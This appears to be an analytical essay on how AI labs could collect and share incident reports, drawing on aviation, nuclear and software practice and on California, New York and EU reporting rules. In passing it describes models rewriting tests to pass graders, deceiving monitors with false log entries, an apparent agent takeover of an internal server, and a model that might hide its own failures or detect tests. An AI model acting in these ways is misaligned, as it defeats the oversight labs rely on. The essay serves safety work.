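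People agree less about what counts as a failure in AI. Wei and Heim found no consensus on what an AI "incident" is as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms, covers very different events. In one, a camera mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate. In another, criminals used deepfakes to get past a bank's identity check. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), by the database's founder, describes both. Inside a lab, one team may call a model's behaviour cheating while another calls it a broken task and a third calls it a security breach. The lab will have to revise its categories as it learns, so it needs to keep the original accounts so that it can reclassify them.

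Teams at a lab also share more than airlines do. Two airlines that fly the same aircraft have separate crews, hangars and computers, whereas teams at a lab may use the same servers and grading software and start from the same model. One fault can then reach all of them on the same day. In the earlier example of ten teams with 0.2 independent failures a year each, a complete central record had at least one report in 86% of years. If every failure came from a shared component and hit all ten teams together, the record would still average two reports a year, but they would arrive ten at a time, about once every five years, and only 18% of years would have any. Ten such reports give no more information than one about how often the component fails. Pooling is then less useful for estimating rates, but a quick warning is more useful, because the first team to notice the fault can tell the other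 nine that they already have it.

Finally, a lab's record is more dangerous than an airline's if it is stolen. The airline would mostly be embarrassed, but a record of how models got past a lab's safeguards could serve as instructions for bypassing those safeguards until the lab fixed them. Wei and Heim distinguish information about security vulnerabilities, which is risky to share, from information about safety hazards, which people need in order to learn, but many of a lab's entries would contain both.

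The models might also read the record. After the apparent takeover of OpenAI's internal server in July, a lab can't assume that an internal database is out of an agent's reach. If the record ended up in training data, a model could learn which tricks the monitors catch. A lab can reduce these risks by keeping the record out of training data, logging who reads it and storing the technical details of an exploit separately from the lesson. These precautions make the record harder to use for the engineers who need it.

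### Which aviation and nuclear practices transfer?

Some people who have studied high-reliability organisations with AI labs in mind expect most of those organisations' practices not to transfer. They argue that aviation and medicine are understood well enough for people to write checklists and reasonably expect them to help. Mistakes there also tend to show up quickly. AI research is mostly not like this, and a lab that imports burdensome practices that don't fit may get only symbolic compliance. Staff then skip steps, nothing bad happens, and skipping them becomes normal, a process usually called the normalisation of deviance.

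This danger is real. Some NASA managers searched the lessons database only as a formality, and staff at Davis-Besse got used to filters that kept clogging with rust. But the objection applies much more strongly to some practices than to others.

This objection applies most to checklists for model behaviour, because nobody can list everything a new model might do. A checklist can still cover the ordinary computer systems around the model. The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests was a familiar kind of fault, and a simple test before each run could have found it.

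Reporting without punishment should transfer well, because it depends on how people react to blame rather than on how well they understand the technology. One version of the objection makes an exception for it. The lab would have to adapt the protection, though, because pilots fear losing a licence, while engineers are more likely to fear looking careless or delaying a launch. A promise not to discipline anyone would do little about the fear of delay, so managers would also have to allow time in the schedule for dealing with reports.

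The freedom to stop work may suit a lab better than it suits a busy airport. Pausing a test or a training run wastes computing time but, like aborting a landing on an aircraft carrier, rarely endangers anyone. Pausing a monitor while the agents it watches keep running is an exception. Airlines also train junior crew to speak up when a captain is making a mistake. The same training could help an on-call engineer who has to tell a senior researcher to stop a test the week before a launch.

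Comparing failure rates between teams doesn't work well in an AI lab. The failures may not be independent, teams may define them differently, and the models may change before there are enough failures for a meaningful comparison.

Requiring every team to respond to a serious warning should work better at a lab than in the nuclear industry. Lab teams often use the same software, so a warning is more likely to apply to them. The nuclear regulator had to ask the Davis-Besse plant about its inspections and received misleading answers, but a central team at a lab could often check every training environment directly.

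A lab is better placed than an airline to simulate failures, which weakens the objection's further claim that these practices work poorly where an organisation can't do so. If the lab has saved the model and the test environment, it can rerun the situation, change one thing and see whether the failure happens again. Anthropic revised its explanation of its incidents after running more tests. However, a model may behave differently if something in the rerun suggests a simulation.

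### The postmortem collections of software companies

Large software companies are a closer model for AI labs than airlines. They change their products constantly, get most of their alerts from machines and have many teams working on shared systems. When a service fails, engineers write a postmortem, and some companies collect these where other teams can read them. Google's handbook on running reliable services recommends blameless postmortems, in which engineers look for what allowed a mistake instead of whom to punish. According to Anandayuvaraj and colleagues, organisations spread the lessons through training for new staff, reviews across teams, newsletters and reading clubs.

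There is little evidence that postmortems change later work. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues observe that the organisations usually held up as examples publish their policies but rarely describe their engineers' experiences of them or show whether the learning lasts beyond the postmortem meeting. Other researchers doubt that companies with a written process always follow it. The popularity of postmortems shows that companies find them worth writing, but this is weak evidence that they work, since people at NASA also thought the lessons database worth keeping.

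A software company or an AI lab could use its own records to count how many of the repairs recommended in postmortems were complete after 90 days, and how many new failures had a cause that an earlier postmortem had already identified. The second figure is more informative, since a team can complete a repair that doesn't work. But someone outside the team would have to judge whether two causes were the same.

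AI training is also harder to undo than most software changes. When an update breaks a website, engineers can often restore the previous version and write the postmortem afterwards. If a model has spent a month learning to cheat, restoring the previous version means losing that month's training. Anthropic staff noticed early that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to a reviewer, so the company lost only three days.

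Training a model is more like building hardware in this respect. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues note that engineers in other fields try to use past failures early in a design, because repairs are expensive later. One common method is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers work through how each part could fail and what would happen if it did. A lab could do this before each large training run. The team would review past failures of the graders, tools and data it was about to reuse, and record what it changed as a result. This would take longer than searching a database when something goes wrong, but the team would learn about past failures while it could still easily act on them.

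### What the law requires, and how soon

Some AI developers also have a legal reason to gather reports centrally. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold and the same definition of a critical safety incident. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

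The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to comply, but developers may choose another, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The EU's enforcement powers over these models were due to begin in August 2026.

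| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same events | 72 hours after determining that one has happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it has |
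| EU code of practice | Serious incidents that the model caused or contributed to, including suspected cases | After becoming aware of the model's involvement: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Both American laws also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore fit the EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches more easily than most of the American categories.

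The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance that a separate part of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. A lab that sells such a system as well as the model inside it might need to consider both sets of rules.

These deadlines are hard to meet if each team keeps its failures to itself, because the lawyers can't assess an event they haven't heard of. If a team reviews its alerts once a week, an event could wait 168 hours, more than twice the time that New York allows. The New York deadline can also start before anyone has decided that the event qualifies. The law refers to the developer without saying which employees' knowledge counts, so it would be risky for a lab to rely on the argument that it only "learned" the facts when a manager did.

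The relevant facts may also be split between teams. One team might know that a model misled a monitor, while another knows that the same model reached an outside system. Each team might know too little to form a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had happened, but someone who saw both reports could know enough.

Some facts about incidents will come from outside the lab. The EU code calls for developers to make it easier for users and other companies to report serious incidents. Wei and Heim found that not all developers had a channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms did not always capture what had happened. If these reports go to customer support, the lab needs a way to pass them to the people who handle incidents.

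An AI lab also needs to preserve the evidence. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the information that points to a coming incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the developer knows about the incident. Developers are therefore supposed to track this information beforehand.

These practices don't require a lab to keep all its records in one place. A first report under the EU code covers basic facts, such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the full analysis of causes is due within 60 days after that. In the meantime, the team can keep the detailed evidence, as long as the lab can find it and keeps the documentation for at least five years. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting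 template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes a standard form for these reports, and a lab could base its internal notice on that form.

The law is a poor guide to what else a lab should record. The EU code covers near misses only if monitoring of a released model has revealed a pattern connected with a serious incident. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, defends narrow duties in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It argues that broad definitions would bury the important reports, and that voluntary sharing suits near misses better. The Forum's members have an interest in narrow duties because they would have to do the reporting. But they have a point, because engineers would probably record fewer failures if every entry went straight to the lawyers as a possible offence.

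SB 53 requires large developers to let staff report concerns internally and anonymously, but only concerns about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 itself. An engineer who finds a badly isolated test machine would normally need another way to report it.

Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to record less. McGregor notes that a court may order a company to hand over its own descriptions of the harm its products did. In March 2026, an American jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction. About 2,000 similar cases were pending at the time. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability.

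An AI lab could do well to share safety requirements without describing the incidents behind them. An engineer can follow a rule that test files must be read-only without knowing which model once rewrote them. But the rule alone would not help someone recognise a new version of the same trick, and a summary edited by lawyers might leave out details that investigators later need. So the lab should also keep the original account, even though a court might one day see it.

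The fines are probably too small to change this calculation much. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, including a failure to report, and up to $3 million for each later one. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

### What labs have said about their incident plans

By November 2025, the labs had published little about how they would handle a serious incident. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found no public framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. The companies may have had internal plans, but outsiders could not check them.

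OpenAI said in its answer to the institute's survey that it had formal response plans covering AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff, and that it had integrated past lessons into them. It could also restore an earlier version of a model worldwide, as it had done when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. The company had most of what a plan should include, but in July 2026 its on-call staff's findings still did not reach the leaders of the next response.

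A drill might have exposed this weakness. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had run at least one full emergency drill in the past year. It also said it had a named incident commander and a 24/7 duty roster, and could restore an older model worldwide within 12 hours. These claims are more specific than OpenAI's but also self-reported. They also concern emergencies, and a lab that is good at switching off a dangerous model may still be poor at telling other teams what went wrong.

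A drill could test both. The organisers could give one team a warning, give a second team a related alert a week later, and measure how long it takes anyone to connect the two.

The labs have also begun to share some information with each other, under an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum reports that this has already led to concrete safety improvements, but its brief does not describe any. A lab can only pass on what the staff responsible for sharing know about, so lessons that stay with one team won't reach other companies either.

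### Could AI search replace a single store?

If an AI system could search every team's records together, a lab would have less reason to move them into one store. Language models can match reports that use different words for the same thing, such as "the model hard-coded the answers" and "tests passed without a working solution". Teams would then have much less need to agree on common terms, and that need has been a weakness of federated records.

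Whenever somebody filed a report, the system could also search automatically for similar ones and send the best matches to both teams. At OpenAI, this might have connected the 27 June alert with the message board that an internal team had noticed in May, if that team had written down what it saw.

Anthropic's use of AI to review its draft Risk Report suggests that AI can make this kind of work much faster. The company's first search for incidents gives less confidence that AI will find every incident, because an AI system can search only the records that somebody has connected to it.

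Raw logs are especially hard to search for rare failures. Anthropic found four serious incidents in about 481 million transcripts. A system that wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in a million would produce about 480 false alarms in a set that size. Written failure reports should be easier to search because there are far fewer of them and a person or a monitor has already identified the event in each one.

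Controlling access is a harder problem. If the system copies every report into its own index, that index becomes a central store, and a thief needs to steal only that. If the system leaves the reports in place and applies each team's access restrictions, an engineer who gets no results can't tell whether there are no matches or only hidden ones. The system could show that a restricted report exists and whom to ask about it, but even this might show an attacker where to look.

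A lab would probably want to use its own models for the search, to avoid sending secret reports to another company. But a model might then have to find reports about its own failures or those of a closely related model. It could have the same blind spots as the model that failed, or in the worst case deliberately leave something out. The lab could plant some test reports and check that the search finds them, though a capable model might recognise the test.

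The lab should also test the search on real failures. It could take 100 pairs of reports that investigators had already linked, hide the links and search with the newer report in each pair. If the older report appeared in the first ten results for 85 pairs, and engineers recognised the connection in 70% of those cases, they would find about 60% of the known precedents. The lab could run a keyword search on the same reports for comparison. Neither test would measure how many failures went unrecorded, and even a good search wouldn't make anyone responsible for acting on what it found.

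### One report in three arrangements

In an invented example, a lab is training a model to write software. A program called a grader tests each of the model's answers and rewards the model if the tests pass. An engineer discovers that the model has been changing the tests so that they always pass. The team makes the test files read-only and restarts training from an earlier copy of the model.

A second team is training another model with the same grader and has not noticed that its model cheats the same way in 3% of attempts. At 50,000 attempts a day, the grader rewards 1,500 cheats a day.

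If the lab has only team-local records, the first team writes a short note about the file permissions on its own page. The note is quick to write and accurate, and it will help the team's next recruit. The second team sees its model's scores rise and thinks the training is going well. It discovers the problem after 24 days, when a tester finds that the model does much worse on real work than the team expected from its scores.

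With a central record, the engineer finishes the repair and files a report on Wednesday. Other teams may still have the weakness it describes, so the security office reviews the report before releasing it. A week later, the database sends the second team a notice about a "grader fault, repaired". The review removed the name of the affected software, so an engineer on the second team has to ask whether the notice applies to them. The engineer asks the same day, but a busier team could easily have ignored the notice. Without automatic notices, the second team might have been no better off than with local records.

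In the two-tier arrangement, teams must notify a central office the same day a model gets around a grader, monitor or barrier, even if they have already fixed the problem. For example, an engineer whose model gets around a grader sends the office three lines on Monday and keeps the full transcripts. On Tuesday, someone at the office looks up which other teams use that grader and phones them. One of those teams pauses its training and asks the engineer's team for details.

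| Arrangement | When the second team learns of the problem | Cheats rewarded since the discovery | What causes the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team-local | Day 24 | 36,000 | Nobody tells the second team |
| Central | Day 9 | 13,500 | Late filing and a security review |
| Two-tier | Day 1 | 1,500 | Looking up who uses the grader |

The figures depend on the invented delays, and a central record with a fast review could do almost as well as the two-tier one. They probably also understate the harm from delay, because a model that earns rewards for cheating should cheat more often as training continues.

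The two-tier arrangement can also fail. If the engineer thinks of the problem as a broken task rather than as a model getting around a grader, the team sends no notice, and the second team is no better off than with local records. The central office could check for this by reading a random 10% of local entries. It would have only a 10% chance of finding any particular unreported problem, but if five teams had each failed to report one, it would have a 41% chance of finding at least one and learning that people misunderstood the rule. The office also needs an accurate list of who uses the grader, or it will phone the wrong teams.

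The lawyers might need to know about the cheating too. Passing a few coding tests dishonestly is probably not a critical safety incident under the Californian or New York law. But if the transcripts show that the model also wrote false log entries to deceive a monitor, the lab would have to consider whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An engineer shouldn't have to decide that alone. If the facts known on Monday were enough for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred, New York's 72-hour reporting period would end on Thursday. In the two-tier arrangement, the central office could involve the lawyers on Tuesday, but the central database would not release its entry until the following Wednesday. With only local records, the lawyers might never hear about it.
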